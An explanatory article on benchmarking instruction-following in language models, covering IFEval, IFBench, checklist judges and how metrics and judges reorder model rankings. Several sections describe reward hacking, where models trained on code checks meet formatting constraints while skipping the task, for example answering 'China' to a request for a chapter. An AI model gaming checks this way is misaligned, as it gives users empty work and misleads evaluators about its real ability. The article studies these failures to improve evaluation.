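# How the alignment of language models with prompted instructions is measured, and how metrics and judges change the comparison

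## What is measured, and the parts of an evaluation

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called a prompt. People use prompts to tell the model what to do, for example to summarise a letter in under a hundred words and in a friendly tone. Developers and buyers mostly use benchmarks to find out how well the answers comply. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring procedure. The score depends on the model, the prompts the evaluator picked, the scoring rule, and who or what applied the rule.

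A prompt from IFBench, a benchmark introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), shows the difficulty of measuring how well a model follows instructions. It sets three requirements, or constraints: define four musical forms (preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads), format the answer as a list, and mark each item with "!?!?" instead of a bullet point. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) print a small model's answers before and after extra training in which a program rewarded it for meeting constraints of this kind. The original model defined each form in a sentence but left out the "!?!?". The retrained model wrote only "!?!?" and the name of each form, without defining any of them.

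A code check is a short program that tests whether an answer meets a constraint, here only the "!?!?". The retrained model passes and the original fails. Yoon and colleagues also had a language model rate the quality of each answer from 1 to 10, and there the original model wins 5 to 1. A third option is a checklist of yes-or-no items. With one item per constraint, the models draw, because the original meets two of the three (list, definitions) and so does the retrained model (list, "!?!?"). It would be just as reasonable to give each of the four definitions its own item, and then the original model wins five to two. A strict reader might not count the original model's four unmarked sentences as a list, in which case the retrained model wins on the three-item checklist.

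The procedures disagree without any of them being mistaken, because the two answers have different faults and each procedure weights those faults differently. The disagreement disappears when one answer is at least as good as the others in every respect and better in some. Yoon and colleagues print another answer, from a model that they trained differently, with both the "!?!?" and the definitions. It ties with the retrained model's answer on the code check, and it beats both of the others on the quality rating and on any of these checklists. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, relied on the same fact when they built a test for judges. They kept a pair of answers only if one met every constraint that the other met and at least one more.

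### What "alignment" covers

Researchers who build these benchmarks often call what they measure "alignment". In a footnote to *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) define it as a model's general ability to follow human instructions and give helpful, high-quality responses, and add that this goes beyond safety. The definition in effect combines complying with the prompt and giving answers that people prefer, and the musical example shows that a response can meet one without the other.

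The definition also leaves a good deal out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, lists harmful instructions among its main risks, because a model can do damage simply by complying. A benchmark that scores only compliance would give such an answer full marks. The *Model Spec* also gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user writes "clean up my desktop". A benchmark would catch that error only if somebody had written down the constraint. OpenAI's later post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats instruction-following as one aspect of behaviour alongside safety boundaries, personality and the expression of uncertainty, and notes that these often fail in different ways. A high score for following instructions is therefore weak evidence about the other aspects of a model's behaviour.

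### Where the instruction sits

An instruction can appear in the user's latest message, in an earlier turn of the conversation ("from now on, answer in French"), or in the system prompt. The system prompt is text that the application's developer places before the conversation, and the user usually does not see it.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the three cases separately, on 1,645 dialogues written with human experts. Models generally did best when all the instructions were in a single message. GPT-5, for example, met all the requirements in 87% of single-message cases, 74% of cases with instructions carried over from earlier turns, and 73% of system-prompt cases. Where the instructions appear can also change which model leads, which a benchmark of only single messages would miss. Claude 4 Sonnet beat GPT-4.1 by 75.9 to 72.1 on single messages and by 61.8 to 57.1 on earlier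 turns, but lost by 53.8 to 59.4 on system prompts.

Instructions in different places may conflict, and someone must then rank them before "following the instructions" has a clear meaning. OpenAI ranks its own system messages above the developer's messages, and the developer's above the user's. If two instructions rank equally, the later one takes precedence. Other evaluators also need such a rule, and their judges have to apply it. Wen and colleagues traced one drop in model judges' accuracy to the judges' failure to distinguish the priority of a system prompt from that of a user's message.

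### Kinds of model

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. An instruction-tuned model is trained further, usually on conversations, to respond to a request rather than continue it. Papers on training sometimes use "base" for the starting model even when it was already instruction-tuned, as Yoon and colleagues do.

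Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, while a proprietary model is available only through its maker's service. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with open-weight models, partly because makers update and withdraw proprietary ones, after which nobody can repeat the measurement.

### The parts, in order

Such evaluations have no settled protocol. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Still, nearly every evaluation has the same eight parts, and each involves a choice.

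The evaluator chooses which kinds of request to include in the prompt set, how many, and how hard they should be. He et al. kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so models presumably score lower on their set than they would on everyday requests.

The evaluator then decides whether to add a system prompt and whether to show the model worked examples of the wanted answer. These additions can determine whether the output can be scored. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, used its own system prompts for many tests with short or multiple-choice answers, to get output that could be scored. It dropped a model's score on a benchmark only if more than 75% of the items remained unscorable, which is a generous limit.

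Evaluators choose the exact version of the model, the company that runs it, the temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each next word) and how much the model reasons before answering. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the same model can differ materially from one provider to another, and that answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero. Reasoning effort can change a score by more than the gap between two models. In He and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 4 Sonnet by 4.6 points when both reasoned at length, but it would have lost by 2.9 if Gemini alone had kept its reasoning to a minimum.

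The evaluator sets a maximum length for the answer, decides how many attempts to collect per prompt, and specifies which part of the output to score. For example, a model may write a page of reasoning before a fifty-word reply, and a word limit should presumably apply only to the reply.

The metric is the rule that turns an answer into a number. Evaluators choose whether that number reflects the constraints the answer meets, a rating of its quality, or a preference for it over another answer.

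The judge is the person, program or language model that applies the rule. Choosing a language model as the judge also includes choosing the wording of its instructions.

Evaluators decide how much partial success is worth when they choose how to average the verdicts. Wen and colleagues score an answer by the share of its constraints that it meets, (j₁ + … + jₙ) / n, where each j is 1 for a constraint met and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues give credit only if the answer meets every item. Yoon and colleagues report both kinds of figure, calculated from the same answers and verdicts, for Tülu 3 8B before and after training with rewards computed by a program. The proportion of answers meeting every item went from 27.7% to 28.4%, a change well within the variation between runs, but the proportion of all items met fell clearly, from 70.4% to 65.6%.

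Finally, the evaluator chooses which models to compare and on what terms. The International Network advises that scoring should always be identical across models, but that prompts and settings need not be. Keeping prompts and settings fixed tests the models under the same conditions, while tuning them for each model tests what each can do at its best. The two approaches can give different results.

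### Four statistics

Accuracy is the share of cases with a correct result. A model whose answers pass on 240 of 300 prompts has an accuracy of 80%.

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Yoon and colleagues compared their own training method with the older one in 1,500 comparisons, which produced 1,065 wins, 222 losses and 213 ties. They counted each tie as half a win, for a win rate of (1,065 + 106.5) / 1,500, or 78.1%. Dropping the ties would have made it 82.8%, and counting only outright wins 71.0%. Their method comes out ahead under all three rules, but win rates from two papers may not be comparable if the papers treat ties differently.

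Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's version, when there are no ties, is (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of models that both orderings place in the same order and D is the number they place in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues publish scores that are a convenient example. IFEval checks answers with code. AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare each answer with one from GPT-4, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

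| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.2 | 39.7 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 87.8 | 45.5 | 55.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2 | 32.0 | 46.5 |

Each column ranks the three models in a different order. Llama and GPT-4o swap places between IFEval and raw AlpacaEval, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5 and Kendall's is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Spearman's correlation between IFEval and the length-controlled scores is −0.5.

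Three models are very few, and the pattern is much clearer across all 23 in the study. Liu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.92 between the more lenient form of IFEval and Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. But much of that agreement comes from separating strong models from weak ones. Among the Arena's top ten models, the correlation calculated from the paper's published scores is only about 0.4. Some drop is expected in any narrower group, but it still matters because people usually choose among the top few models.

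Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the final checks on IF-RewardBench, the annotators agreed 95% of the time, and about 74.6% of the constraints counted as followed. Two people who answered "followed" at that rate without reading anything would agree in 0.746² + 0.254² = 0.62 of cases. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.87, the value Wen and colleagues report. If 95% of the constraints had counted as followed, chance agreement would have been 0.905, and the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.47.

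### When a difference survives

Someone choosing between two models needs to know when a difference in their scores will hold under a reasonable change of metric or judge. A change is reasonable, roughly, if the evaluator could have defended it before seeing any results. Rewording the judge's question is about as easy to defend as any change. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tests this with two methods for steering a model's answers toward a chosen value. For each of 50 pairs of answers, a model judge picked the one that put more emphasis on that value, under three wordings of the question. One method won 20, 24 and 33 of the 50, so the winner changed with the wording even though the answers were the same. Fifty pairs is a small sample and many were close calls, so a wider gap between the methods might well have held.

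Some differences between models remain when the judge changes. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), a study of how models handle general constraints, scored the same task with three model judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost the same results. GPT-5 Nano was stricter but ranked the models in a similar order.

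## Constraints checked by code

A program gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, which people and model judges often fail to do. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built on this consistency. It includes only requirements that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, and leaves out ones like "write with a funny tone", where the standard is unclear.

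Code is most useful for counting. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 820 answers to writing instructions, 429 of which broke at least one constraint. When GPT-4.1 gave a single verdict on each whole answer, it accepted 347 of those 429. When it judged the constraints one by one, it wrongly accepted 81 answers and wrongly rejected 49. When it wrote a small program for each mechanical constraint, such as a word count, it wrongly accepted 23 and wrongly rejected 18. Su and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words rather than count them.

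The programs help only with constraints that code can check reliably. The smaller GPT-4o-mini often wrote code for constraints that needed judgement. For instance, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". With that model, the method did worse than a single overall verdict.

### IFEval's four scores

IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and a program checks each one. They cover length, keywords, letter case, punctuation, language and format. Typical constraints require the model to avoid commas, put the whole answer in JSON (a data format), or finish with an exact phrase. Each of the 541 prompts combines a task with one to three constraints. Zhou and colleagues first appended random constraints to simple tasks, then used a language model to find illogical combinations and reword the remaining prompts, and edited the results by hand. Without the rewording,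 a model might score well just because it handled one particular phrasing.

The benchmark produces four scores, because there are two ways to count and two ways to check. The per-constraint score is the share of all constraints that the answers meet. The per-prompt score is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. Strict checking runs the program on the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose checking runs it on eight versions of the answer and accepts the constraint if any version passes:

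loose(answer, constraint) = 1 if strict(tₖ(answer), constraint) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to 8, and 0 otherwise

Here tₖ(answer) is the kth version of the answer. The versions come from three edits, used alone, together or not at all: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. With these edits, a correct JSON answer that opens with "Sure, here it is:" passes, as does a required postscript that the model put in bold. Some real failures also pass, such as an answer that exceeds its word limit but fits once the first line is deleted. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

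In the IFEval paper, GPT-4 scored 76.9% per prompt and 83.6% per constraint under strict checking, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose checking. These four scores for the same answers span 8.5 points, so an IFEval score of 85 is hard to interpret without knowing which metric was used.

The choice between prompts and constraints can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose that two models each answer four prompts with three constraints apiece:

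| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Constraints met | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Model Y | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Model X makes fewer mistakes, but they are spread over more prompts. If a single mistake makes an answer useless, for example because another program has to read it, Model Y is the better choice. If a person will correct every mistake by hand, Model X leaves slightly less to correct. The two scores are identical when every prompt has one constraint, and they can differ more as the number of constraints per prompt grows.

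### Near the ceiling, and new constraints

By late 2026 the top IFEval scores were close to the maximum. In November 2026 LLM Reference, a website that collects published scores, listed 151 models, with a best score of 96.8. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, was second with 96.7, as measured by its maker, Liquid AI. The gap between the two scores amounts to less than one of the benchmark's 541 prompts. The site has no record of the test setup behind the top score, so the two results may not be the same kind of IFEval score.

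*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* argues that models have become good at the 25 types of constraint in IFEval rather than at following precise instructions in general. Its researchers, mostly at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. They took some constraints from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. The tasks came from unreleased parts of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so that models could not have trained on them. Even models with 2 billion parameters were by then scoring above 80 on IFEval, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50 on IFBench.

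That gap is weaker evidence of overfitting than it appears, because the researchers also designed the new constraints to be hard. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. Even a model that had not been exposed to either benchmark would presumably do worse on these than on an instruction to avoid commas.

The team's training experiments are more convincing. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test uses 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range, so some of what the models learned was evidently tied to particular numbers.

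In another, the team trained the same model in two ways on the same prompts and constraints. On IFEval, one method scored 89.7 and the other 79.7. On IFBench, the same method led by 30.6 to 29.3, a difference of about four prompts. The ten-point lead on the familiar test therefore did not predict a similar lead on unfamiliar constraints. Developers do train on material like this. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes building training data from IFEval's constraint types. A lead on IFEval may partly reflect how closely a developer's training data resembled the test.

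IFBench has since become a standard test too. According to Ai2 (2026), the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis added it to its Intelligence Index in 2025. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a new model, uses it to compare recent open-weight models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), also a model report, uses both IFEval and IFBench, and describes IFBench as a test of whether models generalise beyond the constraint types seen in training. That description will probably become less accurate, since developers now have the same reason to train for IFBench that they had for IFEval.

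Besides adding new types of constraint, test designers can make a test harder by applying constraints to only one part of a document, such as requiring German only in the section on history. In IFEval and IFBench, every constraint applies to the whole answer. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. With whole-answer constraints, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano both scored 0.71 out of 1. With constraints on separate sections, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 and GPT-5 nano 0.59. These scores combine code checks with a model judge's verdicts on content. Some failures may be due to conflicting constraints in the prompts, because Goldstein and colleagues did not check each task for them. Still, someone who tested these two models only in IFEval's format could easily have concluded that they were equally good.

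### Ten versions of one prompt

A model may pass "at least 400 words" and fail "around 450 words" on the same topic. IFEval usually tests only one of these. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFEval++, which tests such similar prompts together. A language model wrote nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three only reword the original. Three add a request that does not affect the score, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. Three change a detail of the constraint or, if it has no adjustable detail, the task. A second model screened out faulty prompts.

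The metric is reliable@k. For a group of k related prompts,

reliable@k = 1 if p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ = k, and 0 otherwise

where pⱼ is 1 if the answer to the jth prompt meets all its constraints under strict checking. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes every prompt in it, and its score is the share of groups that it passes. With k = 1 this is the ordinary per-prompt score.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models with k = 10. GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9 to 78.4. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, from 58.0 to 22.2. The ranking also changed. Qwen3-8B beat Gemma 3 27B on single prompts (87.6 to 84.3) but lost to it on groups of ten (58.8 to 61.6). Among the 26 open-weight models, Gemma rose from 17th place to 7th.

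Part of the drop is simple arithmetic, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance on each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual 78.4% means that its failures cluster in certain groups. Chance also plays a part. For four models, Dong and colleagues gave the original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the output, and counted how often all ten answers passed:

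| Model | One prompt, once | Same prompt, ten times | Ten related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

More than half of the drop appears even when the prompt stays the same for Qwen3-8B, compared with less than a third for Llama. These shares are rough because the runs with related prompts used no randomness, but the two models seem to be unreliable for different reasons.

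Rewording alone lowers scores only slightly, at least for Llama, the best open-weight model. Llama passed the original and all three rewordings in 88.9% of groups, 3.2 points below its single-prompt score. The figure was 80.0% with the three prompts that added a request and 80.6% with the three that changed a constraint or the task. Most of its loss thus comes from prompts with different requirements, and some of these may be harder to meet, since "around 450 words" leaves less room for error than "at least 400".

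A single-prompt score also doesn't show which constraints are fragile. When six strong models had to pass all ten prompts, their average score for including a title fell only from 99.1 to 96.0, but their average for writing entirely in capitals fell from 79.7 to 38.7. On word counts, GPT-5 fell from 96.0 to 88.0 and Qwen3-32B from 83.1 to 40.0, so GPT-5's lead grew from about 13 points to 48.

Someone who can run the checks while using the model can collect several answers and keep one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both rose above Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score. The best model for such a user may therefore not be the one at the top of the published ranking.

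### Training a model on the checks

A program that can score answers can also supply the reward in training. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The IFBench paper applies this method to Tülu-3-8B-DPO, an instruction-tuned open-weight model, with 16 answers per prompt. The training constraints came from IFEval and from IFTrain, a set of 29 additional constraint types that do not overlap with those in IFBench.

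| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After training on code checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training on code checks and predicted preference | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on the code checks greatly improved both constraint scores but cut the model's score from AlpacaEval's model judge by more than a third. The model's scores fell much less on school mathematics (GSM8K), from 84.3 to 83.2, and on a broad test of knowledge (MMLU), from 68.7 to 66.4.

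The team also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts, but removed the constraints from the prompts given to the judge. GPT-4.1 rated the original model's answers higher on both benchmarks, even though the retrained model met more constraints.

This second result does not necessarily indicate a problem, because following a constraint can make an answer more awkward. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, for example, will read worse than a normal recipe. A judge that is not shown the constraint cannot distinguish the awkwardness it requires from bad writing.

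That explanation does not work well for AlpacaEval, whose prompts are mostly ordinary requests without such constraints. On those prompts, the retrained model seems to have become worse at something people want, or at least something the judge rewards. Part of the loss could come from the judge's bias toward long answers, if the retrained model wrote shorter ones. But some of the damage is clear from an answer the researchers print. The prompt asked how a flower shop can maximise its profit and required certain words and formatting. The answer keeps repeating five required words in bold without solving the problem.

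The team's remedy was to add a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If V is the reward from the code checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is about the reward model's average score. An answer that meets the constraints now earns a bonus if it scores above average and a penalty if it does not.

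In the last row of the table, the model kept nearly all of its original AlpacaEval score, but only about 45% of the gain on IFEval and 24% of the gain on IFBench. So the remedy works, but it loses most of the gain on both constraint benchmarks. More training might reduce that loss, since this run was fairly short and used half as many answers per prompt. But as Goldstein and colleagues point out, the reward model does not separately check whether the answer does the task.

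The most extreme case in the paper is Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that the team trained directly on code checks. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, above Claude 4 Sonnet, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on school mathematics. The low scores are not surprising for a model without any other training in following instructions, but they show that a model can do well on code checks and poorly on other tests.

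The conflict is milder in models that the team did not retrain. Of the four they examined, Tülu 3 70B tended to meet the constraints in the same answers that the judge rated highly. Qwen2.5-72B had the most negative relation between meeting the constraints and the judge's rating, which suggests that it prioritizes constraints over the task. A comparison of these two models is therefore likely to depend on whether the evaluator uses code checks or a quality rating.

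### When the check is wrong

The checks always give the same verdict on the same response, but that verdict can be wrong. Strict checking sometimes rejects a good answer for its formatting, such as a postscript in bold. Similarly, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) finds that programs that match answers to mathematics and science questions err mostly by rejecting correct answers.

Formatting errors affect comparisons because some models add bold text or a friendly opening line more often than others, and so lose more points under strict checking. In Zhou and colleagues' results, switching to loose checking raised prompt-level accuracy by 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model. GPT-4 was more than 30 points ahead, so the order didn't change, but a difference like this could easily change the order of two models with close scores. A simple precaution is to report both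 scores and distrust any lead that appears in only one of them.

Other errors are in the prompts. Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval and listed repairs to 49 of its 541 prompts. Most were small clarifications, and 29 of them just specified English. But in five cases the prompt contradicted the program. For example, one prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, while the program accepted only answers with fewer than six. Six more prompts were impossible to satisfy, such as one that required repeating a request that contains commas while using no commas.

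On the original IFEval, a model that followed every prompt exactly would therefore fail at least eleven prompts and score at most 98% per prompt. Impossible prompts lower every model's score equally, but contradictory ones are worse because a model can pass them only by not following the prompt. With top scores near 97%, further gains on the unrepaired benchmark may mean very little.

The programs also pass answers that skip the task, such as the retrained model's list of musical forms without definitions. Goldstein and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and read its answers along the way. Its IFEval score rose from 71.2 to 76.4 and its IFBench score from 27.0 to 43.0. Meanwhile, the median length of its answers to other prompts of the same kind fell from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. By the end, 38% of its answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored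 at least 0.8 out of 1. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word appearing more than four times, the model answered "China" and got full marks.

Models not trained on such checks are much less likely to answer this way, so some IFEval scores are still useful. But a sudden improvement on these benchmarks is a reason to examine the answers themselves, and their length is easy to check first.

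Goldstein and colleagues' solution is to include content requirements in the score. The same model, trained on that score, kept writing answers of several hundred words, although it gained only about a point on both IFEval and IFBench. But no simple program can decide whether a paragraph explains why a championship matters, so they needed a model judge. The judge they chose, Gemma 4 31B, accepted 45 of the 78 answers that human annotators rejected.

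## Checklists marked by a language model

A program can count the words in a letter of apology but can't tell whether the letter sounds sorry. Nearly half of the instructions in *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) are open-ended in this way. Some set a style, such as asking for an explanation in the manner of Shakespeare, with a touch of humour, of how US states got their names. Others describe a situation. A user who asks how to be productive at home and mentions a small child presumably wants advice that allows for the child, though the prompt never says so. Requirements about content can also be hard for a program to check. It can easily count five films, but checking that all five are Chinese and came out before 1990 is harder.

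People can mark such answers, but they are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks prompt a language model to do it. Simply asking the model how good an answer is works poorly. Jiang and colleagues tried this on 100 answers that three experts had also marked. GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counted as meeting every constraint, and its verdicts matched the experts' majority in 67% of cases. Asking about each constraint separately raised the figure to 79%, and also showing GPT-4 how the instruction had grown, one constraint at a time, raised it to 88%. The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time.

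### From an instruction to a list of questions

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) set out what has become the usual procedure of splitting the instruction into yes-or-no questions, having a judge answer each one, and combining the answers. One of its prompts asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. The checklist for this prompt has five questions about the reviews and three about whether there is a summary, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the main points. Any deviation means a "no", so a single review with two sentences fails the question on length.

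An answer that leaves out the summary therefore loses three of the eight marks, while one whose reviews are all two sentences long loses only one. As with the four musical forms, the weight of an instruction depends on how many checklist items the writer split it into.

Even so, checklists seem to make marking more reliable. Three experts scored answers from five models both with the checklist and on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed with each other more when they used the checklist, particularly on the harder instructions.

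A program can also answer some of the checklist questions, since model judges count poorly. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for ComplexBench, a benchmark of 1,150 instructions. For each question, the method extracts the relevant part of the answer, then uses a program if a fixed rule can settle the question and a model if not.

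### Combining the marks

Let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to instruction i meets its jth requirement and 0 otherwise, and let mᵢ be the number of requirements in that instruction. InFoBench reports the share of all requirements met:

pooled share = Σ rᵢⱼ / Σ mᵢ

This gives credit for partial success, and it counts long instructions more heavily. The harder half of InFoBench has 248 of its 500 instructions but 1,560 of its 2,250 requirements. *CFBench* (2024) instead works out the share for each instruction and then averages over the N instructions, so that each counts equally:

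averaged share = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ₁ + … + rᵢₘ) / mᵢ

The choice between the averaged share and the pooled share can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model meets 90% of the requirements in InFoBench's easier instructions and 70% in the harder ones, while another meets 80% and 76%. The first model leads by 80.1% to 78.0% on the averaged share but trails by 76.1% to 77.2% on the pooled share.

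All-or-nothing scoring multiplies the marks instead of adding them:

all-or-nothing = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ₁ × rᵢ₂ × … × rᵢₘ)

One failure makes the product zero, so an answer scores only if it meets every constraint. As with IFEval's per-prompt and per-constraint scores, the scoring method can change which of two models ranks higher. In FollowBench, Llama 2 13B beat Qwen 14B by 49.2 to 47.3 on all-or-nothing scoring but lost by 56.4 to 57.3 on the share of constraints met.

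CFBench also has a score between these extremes, which separates primary requirements from secondary ones. An answer that meets every primary requirement gets 0.5 + 0.5A, where A is its average on the secondary ones. It passes if the result is above 0.8, which means it must meet more than 60% of the secondary requirements. On the harder half of CFBench, o1-preview and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly tied on all-or-nothing scoring (46.2 and 46.0), but DeepSeek-V3 led by 61.6 to 59.2 on the score with priorities. This score depends on someone's judgment of which requirements are primary, and users may disagree with it.

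FollowBench adds a measure of difficulty. Each group of prompts starts from a simple instruction and adds one constraint per level, up to five. The score is the average number of levels that a model passes in a row, starting from the first:

consecutive levels = (1/g) Σᵢ Lᵢ

Here g is the number of groups, and Lᵢ is the highest level in group i for which the model passed that level and every level below it. The best model in 2023, a version of GPT-4, averaged 3.3. Jiang and colleagues read this as an upper limit of about three constraints, but their own data make that doubtful. After failing one level, GPT-4 also failed the higher ones in only 42.2% of cases. The score depends on where a model first fails, which is not quite the same as how many constraints it can handle. A model that fails level 1 but passes the other four scores 0, while one that passes only level 1 scores 1.

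Some requirements make sense only if another one holds. A ComplexBench prompt asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. Other prompts set tasks to do in order, each depending on the one before. Averaging the marks ignores this structure. In ComplexBench, as *When Thinking Fails* (2025) summarises the rule, failing a prerequisite means failing everything that depends on it. In symbols, the credit for requirement j is

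creditⱼ = rⱼ × (the product of rₖ over all prerequisites k of j)

A prompt might say that replies to complaints about delivery should be brief and warm and include the order number. One answer mistakes a delivery complaint for a product complaint but meets the other three requirements, so it scores 75% if all four count equally and 0% under the dependency rule. Another answer recognises the complaint and is brief, but it is cold and omits the order number, so it scores 50% under both rules. The dependency rule therefore ranks the second answer higher, which seems right in this case because a reply to the wrong complaint is useless even if it is warm.

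A model may also pick the right branch of such a prompt by luck. The ComplexBench annotators had put the correct branch in some positions more often than in others, so the team wrote extra versions of each prompt to balance the positions.

### How marking errors build up

If a judge marks each requirement correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will mark every item on a ten-item checklist correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

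Under all-or-nothing scoring, a judge that marks each of ten requirements correctly 95% of the time fails 40% of perfect answers. An answer with exactly one fault passes only if the judge overlooks the fault and marks the other nine requirements correctly, which happens 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 3%, of the time. The errors therefore mostly lower scores, and they also narrow the gap between models. If one model answers 80% of prompts perfectly and another 60%, and all their other answers have one fault, the measured scores are 48.5% and 37.2%, which reduces a true gap of 20 points to about 11.

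Judge errors distort the share of requirements met much less. If the true share is p, the measured share is 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.9p, so a gap between two models shrinks by only a tenth. The dependency rule is more sensitive to errors, because one wrong "no" on a prerequisite also cancels every mark that depends on it.

Real errors are less regular than this. In AdvancedIF, GPT-5 met every requirement in 87% of single-message cases. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, counted about 7.5 requirements per prompt in the single-message cases they took from AdvancedIF. If the judge had rejected 5% of the met requirements at random, even a perfect model would have scored only about 70%. So either the judge wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of met requirements, or its wrong rejections are concentrated in a few answers. We can't infer a similar limit on wrong acceptances from the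 score, because they only raise it.

### How judges err on single requirements

Wrong acceptances are common. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer 141 instructions from InFoBench and ComplexBench. Human annotators labelled each of the 653 constraints as met (555), partly met (33) or not met (65). The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right label 85.8% of the time, while labelling every constraint "met" would have been right 85.0% of the time.

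Accuracy is thus nearly useless on this test, and Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of its true cases that the judge finds with the share of the judge's uses of the label that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this over the three labels, so the rare ones count as much as the common one. Always answering "met" would score about 0.31. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 0.64. Judges did worst on the partly met constraints, which they marked as met more often than as partly met. There are only 33 of these, so the exact figures are rough, but the tendency is a problem for a checklist like InFoBench's, on which any deviation should get a "no".

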